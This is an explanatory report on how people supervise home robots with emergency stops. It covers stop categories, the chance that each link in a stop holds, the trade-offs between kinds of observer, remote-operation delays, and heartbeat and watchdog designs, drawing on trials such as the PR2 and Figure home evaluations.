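# Human emergency-stop supervision of home robots: who watches, and how well they can stop a robot in time

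## What it means to watch a home robot with an emergency stop

In emergency-stop supervision, a person watches a robot work and stands ready to halt it by pressing a button. This observer may be in the same room or may watch through the robot's cameras from another building. Researchers and companies use this kind of supervision when testing autonomous robots in people's homes, because the robots can attempt chores such as laundry but are not yet reliable enough to be left unsupervised. The emergency-stop button was originally factory equipment, and most of what engineers know about using it also comes from factories.

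### The robots

Many home robots are mobile manipulators, which the draft robotics vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines as an arm mounted on a mobile platform. One example is Stretch 4, which the American company Hello Robot sells to researchers. It has a telescoping arm that moves up and down a mast on a wheeled base, and it weighs 85 pounds (39 kg). Humanoids have a head, a body and limbs and move roughly as people do. Feeding robots are arms that bring food to the mouth of someone who cannot lift a fork. Care robots are a looser group, and ISO's safety standard for them (2014) covers mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry a person. What counts as a dangerous movement depends heavily on the kind of robot. A feeding arm normally brings a utensil right up to someone's face, so a bad movement may differ from a good one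 by a few centimetres.

By late 2026, home robots can do some chores in houses they have never entered. In September, the company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reported that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A Chinese-language account, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials. A rival company, 1X, is taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder chores.

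People stood by during Figure's trials too. Under the scoring rules described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a trial counted as a failure if a human intervened even once for safety. Many of the 183 failures may have been no worse than a toy left on the rug, but nobody can tell beforehand which failures will be harmless.

Supervision also reduces the benefit of owning the robot. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that household robots were two to ten times slower than people. They thought this mattered little for most chores, since the owner can do something else in the meantime, but an owner who supervises the robot has to spend that time watching it.

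### Why nobody can list the failures in advance

A traditional industrial robot follows a program that an engineer wrote line by line. Most of the new home robots run on a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The common type is the vision-language-action model, which Anthropic, an AI company that tests how well its models control robots, describes in much the same way. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer explained that to train a policy, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and developers then fit a model to the recordings.

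The robot's trained model contains no rule such as "never swing the arm above the sofa" that a safety engineer could look up and check. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and its makers find out what it does mostly by running it. Testing covers the situations somebody thought to test, but others keep coming up in a home.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, says that open-ended variability, distribution shift and compounding errors undermine these policies in use. Distribution shift means that the robot encounters scenes unlike those in its training recordings, perhaps with a glass table or a mug with an odd handle. Errors compound because each movement changes what the cameras see next. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre off and the mug tilts. The demonstrators rarely tilted a mug, so the policy's next movement is less reliable.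 Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that a failed attempt can break something or leave the robot in a situation where its original plan no longer works.

Bigger models have not removed the problem. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes how general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began to direct robots and, within weeks, matched or beat purpose-trained policies on many benchmarks. Such a model reasons about the request, then calls skills, some of which are learned policies that can still perform worse when the scene or the instruction changes. It also widens the range of things a robot might attempt, which makes the robot more useful to its owner but harder to supervise.

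Home robots also break down in ordinary ways. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) lists software crashes, worn hardware and unpredictable interactions among the failures of household robots, and treats some of them as inevitable. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* mentions a failed motor board and a forgotten process still running on the robot. An observer therefore has to recognise danger in movements that neither they nor the makers have seen before, without a checklist of dangerous movements.

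### The kinds of stop

An emergency stop is a control, usually a red push-button, that a person uses to halt a machine immediately when danger appears. In the manual for one of its industrial arms, ABB uses the term for the state that the button produces. That state overrides all other robot controls, cuts drive power to the motors, and lasts until someone resets it by hand. The manual reset keeps the robot from restarting as soon as the observer releases the button.

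A run-stop is a button that pauses a robot's motors. It looks like an emergency stop but has no certified safety guarantee. On Hello Robot's Stretch, the button is on the robot's head. Tapping it disables the main joints and makes the button flash, and holding it down for more than two seconds lets the robot move again. Hello Robot states that the run-stop is "not equivalent to an Emergency Stop found on industrial equipment". By contrast, Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* says that an outside body certifies the stop functions on the company's factory arms, and that two independent channels monitor each other so that a single fault cannot disable the stop. A run-stop may work every time someone presses it, but its maker does not guarantee that it will work after an internal fault.

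A robot's own sensors or safety circuit trigger a protective stop without a person's help, for instance when a scanner detects someone too close or the arm pushes harder than its limit allows, as it might against someone's shoulder. Some protective stops end by themselves once the cause has gone, so a robot that stopped for a dog may start moving again when the dog walks away. The kinds of stop sometimes overlap. For example, researchers can configure Stretch so that its tilt sensor triggers the run-stop.

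Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the motion and the power, and the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three such categories. The household cases below are illustrations.

A category 0 stop cuts power at once. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path. For example, an arm swinging too fast towards a cupboard stops quickly but may clip a glass that its planned path would have cleared.

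A Category 1 stop brakes the robot and then cuts its power. A robot carrying a laundry basket across the living room would slow down along its route, come to rest and then lose power. Its path stays predictable, which helps anyone standing nearby.

In a category 2 stop, the robot brakes and keeps its power on so that it can hold its position. This suits a feeding arm that stops because the diner has turned away, since the arm can keep a spoonful of hot soup level.

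Stops with the same name can belong to different categories. Universal Robots builds its emergency stop as category 1, while ABB's default for the arm in that manual is category 0. Protective stops are not always category 2, since Universal Robots uses category 0 when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of its control system develops a fault. Two robots with identical-looking red buttons can therefore stop quite differently, and an observer who has practised on one may misjudge the other.

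### What has to go right

Pressing the button is one event in the middle of a chain. Take a wheeled robot that is wiping the worktop beside a gas stove. Its forearm drifts towards a burner knob. For the stop to succeed, all of the following must hold:

1. The observer is looking at the robot, and not at a phone or a child in the next room.
2. They notice the drift, although the robot's own body may hide the arm from where they stand.
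3. They judge it dangerous. An arm near a stove knob looks a lot like an arm wiping around a stove knob.
4. They press the button, which means that it is within reach and that they do not spend a second wondering whether they are overreacting.
5. The signal arrives. A wireless controller with a flat battery breaks the chain here, and Hello Robot lists flat controller batteries among the problems to expect.
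6. The robot halts before the arm reaches the knob.
7. The halted state is itself safe. If the arm has already turned the knob, the motors are still and the gas keeps flowing.

A stop succeeds only if every link in the chain holds. Let p₁ be the chance that the observer is looking, p₂ the chance that they notice given that they are looking, and so on, with each chance conditional on the earlier links holding. The chance of a successful stop is then the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇. If each link holds 95% of the time, the product is about 0.70, so about three in ten dangerous movements get through. At 99%, the product is still only 0.93. These figures are invented, but whatever the real values are, the product can never exceed its smallest factor. If an observer watches for 60% of a session, and dangerous movements come at random moments and end before the observer looks back, the observer can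 stop no more than 60% of them, however fast or well certified the button is.

People tend to forget the last link because a robot that has stopped moving looks safe. Its arm may still be holding a knife. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a counter, a stop that holds position keeps the hand pinned, and the person needs a way to get free. A two-legged robot may fall over when it loses power. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* makes a related point about software. When a user interrupts a task, the system must not only request that the movement be cancelled but also check that the robot has stopped and is holding a suitable position before it starts anything that conflicts with the old movement.

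### How a home differs from a factory cell

Factories solved much of this by keeping people away from the robot. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the American workplace safety agency OSHA, describes the usual layout. Guards separate workers from any robot that doesn't need to interact with them. Engineers define a restricted space that the robot cannot leave and a safeguarded space around it, and a trained worker programs the arm. OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, though even then a complex program can contain rare movements that surprise people.

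A home has no equivalent of the fence line. ISO treats a mobile robot's maximum space as the full volume it can theoretically reach by travelling, which in a flat with the doors open is roughly the whole flat. The danger zone moves with the robot, and walls, doorways and kitchen islands often block the observer's view of it. BMW reported using extra safety barriers and partitions in its pilot with Figure's humanoid robots, according to Salvador's summary. Such barriers are impractical in a home, where the robot has to work in the same spaces people use, for example to make a bed.

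The people in a home are different as well. Hello Robot wants an experienced researcher to monitor Stretch at all times and everyone nearby to know that the robot could be dangerous. Visitors can understand this, but a toddler or a cat cannot, and either may come up behind the robot at floor level without warning.

The house itself also contains hazards. Hello Robot tells users to keep Stretch at least three metres from stairs and other drops, to keep it away from liquids, open flames and hot surfaces (its covers are flammable), and never to let it hold anything sharp. Rollers at the shoulder can pull in long hair. These rules are sensible for a laboratory, and the company sells the robot for research in controlled indoor spaces, without the certifications that consumer use at home would require. In a home, the rules would keep the robot out of almost all of a working kitchen and off any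 landing at the top of a staircase. Many people would most like help in the kitchen, but Rivière and Denain point out that kitchens vary enormously and that timing can make a cooking error impossible to undo.

Some factory robots also work next to people. These collaborative robots limit their own speed and force, and Universal Robots alone has sold more than 100,000 of them. But the firm that installs one has to assess the risks of the complete installation, including the tool on the end of the arm, whereas a household changes the robot's surroundings several times a day. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards was lagging behind the technology.

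The industrial manual *Robot stopping functions* classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids its use as a substitute for safeguarding. In a factory cell, the fence provides most of the protection, and the button covers the remaining risks. If a home robot has no fence and nothing replaces it, the observer with the button must also provide the protection the fence would have given.

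## Choosing who watches: researchers, company staff, caregivers, users or remote operators

The person who supervises a home robot in place of a safety fence can be a researcher, an employee of the robot's maker, a caregiver, the user, or a remote operator watching through cameras. This choice determines how far the observer is from the robot, what else they have to do, how well they know the machine, how much the supervision costs, and who can see inside the home.

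A stroke in 2002 left Henry Evans paralysed and unable to speak. He and his caregivers have been testing robots in his home for about 15 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026), he says their first concerns about any robot are "Where is the emergency stop, and how do you activate it?" He says the stop "gets used surprisingly often".

Evans gave no count of the presses, and he made the remark while arguing for wheeled robots over two-legged ones, which collapse when someone stops them. Some presses may have been routine, such as parking the robot for the night. Even so, few households have as much experience, and in this one the stop serves a real purpose. Evans cannot walk over to a robot and press its stop button, so someone else usually has to be near enough to do it.

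### Researchers who move in

*In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2018) gives one of the fullest descriptions of a supervision arrangement. Two researchers lived in Evans's home for seven days in September 2016 and observed all use of a PR2, a human-sized robot with two arms and a wheeled base. Evans had free use of the robot, which he steered with a head-tracker and a single mouse button. He used it for tasks such as feeding himself yogurt and shaving.

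This supervision was labor-intensive. Evans used the robot in 16 sessions totalling about 22.5 hours, so two observers spent roughly 45 person-hours watching, on top of being available at short notice all week. They also took notes, filmed, moved the robot's power cord from socket to socket as it travelled around the house, and connected a cable to the shaver each time the robot had grasped it. Sending two people makes sense because one person can't plug in a cable and watch the robot arm at the same time.

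A second observer helps less than it might seem, though. If each of two people in the same room overlooks one dangerous movement in five, both will overlook more than the one in 25 expected if their misses were independent, because a cupboard door can block both their views and each may assume that the other is watching. Explicitly assigning one person only to watch, while the other handles cables and notes, avoids that assumption.

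The researchers also engaged the robot's safety stop between sessions so that it could not move while unattended. Any household could do the same at no cost. The observers were one of several safeguards, as the team had also covered the grippers and base with foam, made the arms more yielding and kept their movements slow. The week passed without incident, but 22.5 hours with one expert user is too little to say much about rare accidents.

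The household gave up a good deal of privacy. Two visitors slept in the house, and during sessions the robot saved a camera image every four seconds, about 20,000 over the week. The researchers paused formal observation outside the sessions so the couple could relax.

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, which lasted twelve days in the home of a 39-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. He wore sleeves that picked up electrical signals from his forearm muscles, and software translated these into commands for a Stretch robot. A scanner slowed the robot's base as it approached obstacles. The arm and wrist had no similar protection against collisions, so the user watched them through the robot's cameras while one researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot.

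That researcher was busy too. The software needed retraining about twice a day, usually because a sleeve had slipped or the contact with the skin had changed. The tasks ranged from wiping the man's face to fetching an energy drink from another room, along a narrow hallway. The best place for an observer to stand during face wiping is beside the user's head, but when the robot fetches a drink, the observer has to follow it down the hallway without getting in its way.

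Researchers are a good choice for early trials because they know how the robot usually behaves and can follow it wherever it goes. But being so used to the robot may also make them slower to stop it. Someone who has seen an arm wobble harmlessly a hundred times may wait a little longer when a wobble is the start of a fall.

### Company staff in rented homes

A success rate can reveal very little about supervision, as with the 56% from Figure's September 2026 evaluation. The company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that it had rented the 30 test homes, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and linked to Figure's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*.

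*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean account of Figure's write-up, reproduces the results by task. The robots made the bed in 94 of 140 trials, folded all the towels in 87 of 140 and put away all the toys in 56 of 140. Figure discloses that a trial ended as a failure when a person had to step in for safety, so people were in a position to intervene.

The results chart counts only successes, so a trial that someone stopped because the robot was about to fall onto a coffee table looks the same as one in which the robot left a toy under the sofa. The number of safety interventions could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 183 (44% of trials). The chart and scoring rule also don't show how many people stood by, where they stood or what they would have pressed. Figure could settle most of this by publishing the number of trials that ended in a safety stop.

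智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the company's video, in which staff scatter objects around a room and the robot puts them into a basket that a person hands it, so at least one person was within arm's reach of a working humanoid. Someone holding out a basket can't easily press a stop button, so a test like this needs either another person to press it or a stop button that the helper wears.

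The time limits also allow a rough estimate of how long people spent watching. 박 reports limits of one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. With up to 15 toys, four towels and two pillows, the longest possible trials are 15, 12 and four minutes. At 140 trials per task, that makes at most about 72 hours. Figure also ran another 420 trials with a weaker policy, trained without the company's large dataset of human behaviour, which raises the maximum to about 145 hours, excluding the time needed to reset the scene between trials. A company testing a product can manage this much watching, but no household could keep it up.

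The weaker policy succeeded in only 8% of trials, and an observer who knew which policy was running might well have stopped that one sooner. 爱范儿 reports that the evaluation was blind, which would have removed this bias if whoever could stop the robot was also blinded. Separately, counting every intervention as a failure could affect when employees press the stop button, since they have an obvious interest in a good score.

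Renting the houses also largely avoided the privacy question, since the company could choose homes where nobody was living at the time. The empty homes made the observer's job easier too, because the employee had to watch only the robot and some colleagues, without also watching for a young child who might climb into the toy basket.

### Caregivers and relatives

Before the PR2 trial, Grice and Kemp trained Jane Evans, Henry's wife and main caregiver, to switch the robot on, use its run-stops and drive it with a game controller. They reviewed the manufacturer's safety instructions with the couple and left them an eight-page manual that also covered recovery from errors. This training is a useful minimum for anyone who takes over from a researcher. Learning to drive the robot matters as much as learning to stop it, because a stopped robot may be blocking the bedroom door or leaning over the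 bed.

Caregivers know things about the household that engineers don't, such as that the patient's cough is harmless or that a certain look means pain. This knowledge is particularly valuable when the patient cannot speak. Caregivers are also already in the house, so the family gives up no further privacy by letting them watch.

The problem with having caregivers watch the robot is the time it takes. If Jane Evans had watched every session alone, she would have spent 22.5 hours on it that week, more than half of a full-time job. Assistive robots are supposed to relieve caregivers, but a caregiver who has to watch a robot for ten minutes while it brings a drink could have brought the drink in one minute.

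A caregiver will often do something else while supervising the robot, such as cooking or changing the sheets. That may be acceptable when a slow robot is wiping a table in the same room, but not when a robot has a spoon in someone's mouth. The PR2 trial does not show how well a caregiver supervises alone, because the two researchers observed every session.

Paid caregivers change shifts, so each new caregiver has to learn where the stop is and what the robot does after someone presses it, ideally by pressing it once while the robot is moving in an empty room. Evans's two questions would be a good way to start any handover.

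### The person the robot serves

During feeding or shaving, the user is the person closest to the robot and has the strongest reason to stop it, but whether they can depends on their physical abilities and the controls. Evans can move his head through a limited range, bend his left elbow a little and contract his left thumb. He can click a mouse but cannot reach a button on the robot. He types about 15 words a minute, so typing "stop" would take him around four seconds.

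A stop button on the screen is faster. In a second study, Grice and Kemp had 15 people with severe motor impairments across the United States steer a PR2 robot in Atlanta from their own computers. Participants used their usual tools for browsing the web, including trackballs, head-trackers, an eye-tracker and voice control. A pointing test measured their speed in bits per second. Such tests usually define the difficulty of hitting a target of width W at distance D as log₂(D/W + 1) bits, so a farther or smaller target is rated as harder.

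Clicking a stop button 2 cm wide and 14 cm from the cursor has a difficulty of log₂(14/2 + 1) = 3 bits. At the group's average of 2.36 bits per second, this would take about 1.3 seconds. The fastest participant, at 4.58 bits per second, would need 0.7 seconds, and the slowest, at 0.71, would need 4.2. These times exclude noticing the danger and deciding to stop the robot. Making the button 6 cm wide would cut the slowest participant's time to about 2.4 seconds, so a larger button is an easy way to shorten the delay.

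A control that stops the robot unless the user keeps acting is better still. The PR2's base has a hold-to-run control, so it moves only while the user holds the mouse button down. For the arms, each click moves a hand by one step of 1.5, 4, 11 or 25 cm, and then the hand stops until the next click. A wrong click could still drive a gripper into someone's face at the largest step, but it could do little harm at the smallest.

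The man in the study by Yang and colleagues could stop giving commands by relaxing his forearms, or switch off gesture control with a spoken command. Even when the robot was navigating automatically between rooms, it moved along its route only while he kept making a gesture. The software checked his muscles every 40 milliseconds and issued a command only if at least six of the last eleven readings agreed. If all eleven readings were "forward" when he relaxed, the command would lapse after six new readings, or about a quarter of a second. The filter that causes this delay also cut accidental commands from several per cent of readings to half a per cent or less.

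A spoken stop suits people who can speak, though a speech recogniser may miss a shout over a running tap. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a separate monitor that listens for interruptions and can halt the current movement without waiting for the large model to finish reasoning. It would not help Evans unless he could also trigger it with a click.

Users also differ in whether they can feel the robot touching them. Evans has full sensation, so he would feel a gripper pressing on his hand. The man in the muscle-signal study has no feeling below his injury, so a robot could lean on his leg without his noticing. On one of his bad days, he had not slept the night before and appeared to miss several cues in a session, and a user in that state is not a dependable observer.

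In the Hobbit trials, care robots spent weeks in the homes of 16 people over 75, and no researcher moved in with them. When there were no visitors, the resident was the only person close enough to press a button on the robot. Hobbit was meant to detect falls, but a resident who has fallen and cannot get up cannot reach that button, and may be lying in the robot's path. For such a household, a stop that the resident wears is more useful than a better button on the robot, and the robot should attempt only chores whose results would be tolerable if nobody stopped it.

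Users should nearly always have their own emergency stop, because it is their body and their home. They should be the sole observer only when the robot is light and slow, the task keeps it away from their face, and they have shown that they can stop it even when tired.

### Remote operators

1X includes remote human help with its humanoid, NEO. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, wrote in July that operators would control the robot at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously, and noted doubts about users' privacy. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, wrote that AI models handle some tasks and people connect remotely to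 do the rest.

These descriptions cover two different jobs. An operator in a headset who moves the robot's arms is driving the robot and can stop it by holding still. If that operator misjudges the distance to a vase, nobody else is watching unless the company assigns a second person or someone at home happens to look. An operator who watches while the AI works is an observer in the sense used so far, and can intervene when the AI makes a mistake, but only after noticing it. Before buying, a household should find out which kind of operator it will get for each chore and whether anyone in the room can also stop the robot.

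Remote operators are limited first by what they can see. When a user of the PR2 interface moves one of the robot's hands, the robot's head automatically follows the fingertips. This is convenient for grasping a cup, but it leaves the floor behind the robot off the screen. If the robot's touch-sensitive covering detects contact outside the picture, the nearest edge of the screen flashes red, but this warning comes only after the robot has touched something. The user in the muscle-signal study also had trouble judging how far the gripper was from objects. Yang and colleagues gave him a depth view from the wrist and a wide-angle camera. He was often at home with the robot, but he too had to watch it remotely whenever it went into another room.

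A camera mounted high in a corner would let a remote observer see a toddler approaching the robot from behind. But the observer is a stranger, who would also see the family and whatever is on the table, all day if nobody switches the camera off. Households give up more privacy to remote observers than to any other kind, and they give up more as the view improves. Running the cameras only while the robot is working, with a light that shows when someone is watching, limits the intrusion without reducing what the observer can see of the robot's work.

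A remote observer also sees the robot with a delay, which lengthens the reaction time, measured from the start of a dangerous movement to the press of the button. The stop command then takes time to reach the robot, which lengthens the signal delay, measured from the press to the moment the motors receive the stop. If the video is late by a time a, the command takes a time b and the robot moves at speed v, the robot travels v × (a + b) farther than it would if the video and command arrived instantly.

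If an arm moves at half a metre per second, the video is 0.2 seconds late and the stop command takes 0.1 seconds, the arm travels an extra 15 cm. That rarely matters when a robot is picking up toys in an empty room, but it is more than the distance between a feeding arm's spoon and the back of the throat. If the video also freezes for a second during the movement, the extra distance grows to as much as 65 cm. These speeds and delays are invented, but measured values can be put into the same formula. Freezes matter more than the average delay, because a household's connection can be fast all afternoon and then stall when someone starts a video call.

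Grice and Kemp designed their system to tolerate unreliable networks. Except when driving, the robot completes each small movement on its own after a click, so it does not need a steady stream of commands. All 15 participants operated it successfully over ordinary internet connections, although one other eligible person did not take part because their connection was too slow. This is good evidence that people can control a robot from far away when it waits for their commands. It is much weaker evidence that they could stop an autonomous robot in time, because a user who commands every step already knows what the robot is about to do.

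Remote observers therefore suit chores where a one-second delay in stopping the robot does no harm. The robot also needs to stop by itself when the connection drops, because otherwise it would keep moving with no one watching.

### One observer for several robots

At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, NEO's $499 monthly fee would pay for about 25 hours of a remote operator's time, or 50 minutes a day, leaving nothing to cover the cost of the robot. A company that wants its robots to work several hours a day therefore has to assign several robots to each operator or leave the robots unwatched most of the time.

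Sharing a remote operator among several households works well when a robot needs help with a task. A robot that cannot open a jar can wait until the operator has finished with another household. Sharing works poorly in emergencies, because an operator who responds 20 seconds after a robot begins to tip a pan of hot oil is too late to prevent the spill.

The more robots one observer watches, the more often several will need close watching at once. Suppose that each robot needs it 10% of the time, independently of the others. When one robot needs the observer, the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 robots does too is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is 10% with two robots, 34% with five and 61% with ten. This assumes that the observer always knows which robot needs attention. An observer who doesn't know has to keep switching between screens, and one who divides their time equally among five robots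 watches each for only a fifth of the time.

It makes sense for one operator to answer requests from many robots but watch only one at a time through anything dangerous. The scheduling software can help by starting one risky step at a time. For example, the robot in house A waits to handle the kettle until the operator has watched the robot in house B get down from the step stool. If the danger could come at any moment, the company can't schedule around it and needs one observer per robot.

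### Matching the observer to the robot and the home

The documented cases involve different robots, users and tasks, so they do not directly show that one kind of observer outperforms another. The matches below are based on what the cases show each kind of observer can see and reach. "Trained" means having learned at least what Jane Evans learned, including how to move the robot after a stop.

| Household and task | Robot | Observer | Conditions |
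|---|---|---|---|
| First trials of a new policy, adults only | Humanoid or mobile manipulator | Two researchers or company staff in the room | One only watches; the other handles cables, objects and notes |
| Feeding, shaving or face-wiping; user has feeling and a quick way to signal | Feeding arm or mobile manipulator | The user, plus a trained caregiver or researcher within arm's reach | Test the user's stop at the start of each session |
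| The same tasks; user signals slowly or cannot feel contact | Feeding arm or mobile manipulator | A trained caregiver or researcher at the user's side | The observer does nothing else; the user still has a stop |
| Fetching things from another room for someone in bed | Wheeled mobile manipulator | A trained person who walks with the robot | The user's camera view is an addition, not a replacement |
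| Tidying or folding laundry, adults only | Light, slow wheeled robot | Remote operator, one robot at a time during risky steps | Wide room view; robot stops if the connection drops |
| Any chore with small children or pets about | Any | A trained adult in the room | A second adult minds the children; otherwise the robot stays off |
| Older person living alone, robot stays for weeks | Light wheeled care robot | The resident, with remote help on request | Wearable stop; only chores that are tolerable if nobody presses it |

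## Choosing the stop device and what the robot does when it is pressed

An observer beside the robot can press a button on its body, while an observer in another building depends on a network connection. Any stop device can fail. Some failures halt the robot and waste a few minutes, but others leave it moving and nobody can stop it.

| Device | Common failure | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
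| Button on the robot | The observer can't reach it | Keeps running |
| Wired button | Cut cable or loose plug | Stops, if the motors need current through the button in order to run |
| Wireless button | Flat battery or lost radio link | Keeps running, unless silence triggers a stop |
| On-screen button | Frozen app or lost network | Keeps running, unless silence triggers a stop |
| Spoken stop | Missed word or dead microphone | Keeps running |
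| Hold-to-run control | The person drops it | Stops |
| Wireless hold-to-run control | Lost radio link | May repeat its last command, unless silence triggers a stop |

### Using the devices in a home

A button on the robot needs no radio link, and nobody can leave it in another room. But the observer has to be within reach of the robot to press it, and on a Stretch that may mean reaching past a moving arm to the head. *Care-O-bot 4 Safety*, a guide to a service robot, describes buttons on the front and back of the torso, so people on either side can reach one. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, put stop buttons on the arm of their tracked rescue robot. That arm reaches 1.54 m from the robot's centre, so a person caught in the gripper might not be able to reach a button on the body.

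A wired button lets the observer stand a few metres back. It suits a feeding arm clamped to a table, but a robot that fetches things from other rooms would drag the cable around door frames and trip people. A wireless button avoids these problems, but the observer can pick up the wrong one. In *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) advise teams with identical robots to label both the robots and their controllers.

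On-screen and spoken stops depend on the most equipment. A tap on a phone passes through the app, the home network and usually the robot's own computer. With a spoken stop, a dead microphone and a quiet room both produce silence, so the fault can go unnoticed until someone shouts. Both kinds are best used in addition to a hardware stop. A user like Henry Evans still needs an on-screen stop, and a second person should hold the hardware one.

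With hold-to-run control, the robot moves only while someone holds down a button. Bu and colleagues chose it for two wheeled trash barrels that hidden researchers steered around New York plazas for about 20 hours. The motors were idle by default, and letting go of a gamepad button stopped them. An operator who lets go by accident, for example by tripping or dropping the controller, therefore also stops the robot.

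A hold-to-run button occupies a hand the whole time. The New York operators complained that the tiny buttons on their gamepads hurt their fingers, and an observer who has to hold a button through an hour of laundry folding may be tempted to tape it down. A frightened person may also squeeze harder instead of letting go. For this reason, many handheld controllers for factory robots have a three-position switch that stops the robot when the person either releases it or squeezes it hard. In a home, it makes sense to use hold-to-run for short, risky steps, such as lifting a kettle, and an ordinary stop button for the rest.

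### Heartbeats and watchdogs

During early tests of the trash barrel robots, Bu and colleagues found that a motor controller could keep carrying out the last command it had received. If a robot rolled out of radio range just before the stop command arrived, it kept going. Changing the operator's software could not help, because no message could reach the robot. Hold-to-run doesn't solve this by itself either, since the robot still has to receive the signal that the operator has let go.

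The remedy was a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller that shuts down the motors if no command arrives for one second, whatever the last command was. The operator's software sends commands continuously, even when the command is zero speed. After a shutdown, the motors stay off until a researcher clears the lock. One second is fairly long indoors, because a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 50 cm before the motors shut down.

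Engineers call the stop device's regular messages to the robot a heartbeat. The robot moves only while it keeps receiving them, so a flat battery, a crashed transmitter or a lost radio link stops it just as pressing the button would. A heartbeat shows that the device is working, but not that anyone has it within reach, since a remote left on the kitchen counter keeps sending messages. On a phone, the part of the app that handles the stop button should send the heartbeat, because a background process might keep sending messages while the screen is frozen.

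Fabian and colleagues built a heartbeat, a regularly repeated signal, into Athena's handheld stop. The handheld sends its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio links and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower radio system with a longer range. If nothing arrives on any of the three links for 300 milliseconds, the robot cuts power to its motors. The motors also need the receiver to keep a voltage on a wire, so unplugging the receiver stops the robot too. The transmitter and receiver cost about €83 in materials.

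The team tested the remote in five radio conditions. They switched the stop 1,000 times in each condition and measured the delay between the change on the handheld and the change in the robot's power output.

| Condition | Measured delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight, 12 m | 8 ± 3 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 ms | 62 ms |
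| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 ms | 128 ms |
| LoRa only, clear line of sight, 12 m | 249 ± 4 ms | 268 ms |

These signal delays are short. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 4 mm in 8 ms and about 6 cm in 128 ms. The longest delays matter more than the typical ones because the observer can't choose which press will be slow. The pillar made no difference to the typical delay but roughly quadrupled the longest one. In a home, the observer's own body or a refrigerator could block the signal similarly.

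The researchers timed the power coming back on rather than going off. They reasoned that a radio message takes equally long either way, and that timing the cut would have included the 300 ms timeout and the time the voltage takes to fade. That is reasonable for measuring the radio, but the figures leave out the time the motors take to lose power and the robot takes to stop moving. The tests could also miss rare faults, because even if all 1,000 switchings in a condition worked, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

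The heartbeat makes such failures much less dangerous. Each message repeats the current state, so if one stop message gets lost, another follows 50 ms later. If every link fails at the moment of the press, the timeout still cuts the power within about 300 ms. With a stop device that sends only a single message, the robot never stops if that message gets lost.

A shorter timeout would limit the delay further but cause more false stops. If a single link carries 20 messages a second and loses 10% of them at random, a 300 ms timeout would cause a false stop roughly once every 15 hours, because it takes about six losses in a row to trigger. A 150 ms timeout takes only three, so it would cause one about once a minute. Real losses come in bursts, for instance while a microwave oven is running, so false stops could be much more frequent. Athena's three links reduce them without lengthening the timeout.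 The extra links are worth having because an observer whose robot freezes every minute will soon look for a way to disable the timeout.

Old commands can delay a stop even when the connection works. If a robot's software queues movement commands, a stop at the back of the queue runs only after the commands ahead of it. Bu and colleagues suggest discarding old commands in favour of new ones.

### Keeping the stop separate from the policy

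The computer that runs a robot's policy also processes its camera images and often does much else, so it can fail in many ways. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-armed, remotely operated robot whose main computer hung completely once during testing. If a stop button only sends a request to such a computer, the observer can't use it to stop the robot during a hang, and the motors may keep following their last command.

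A stop circuit should therefore work without the policy, the main computer or the home network. On Athena, electronic switches on a separate circuit board can cut power to the motors. The buttons on the arm are wired to these switches, so they work even if the board's processor fails. The remote stop needs that processor, which is a good reason to keep the wired buttons as well.

Lenz and colleagues also fitted an external watchdog that restarts the main computer if it hangs. The robot then resumes work automatically in less than a minute. This made sense in a competition where the team could not step in, but in a home, someone might by then be leaning over the robot to see what was wrong. The robot's arms also restart automatically after their own safety stops, but only if nobody has engaged the manual emergency stop. A home robot should stay still after any emergency stop until a person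 resets it by hand.

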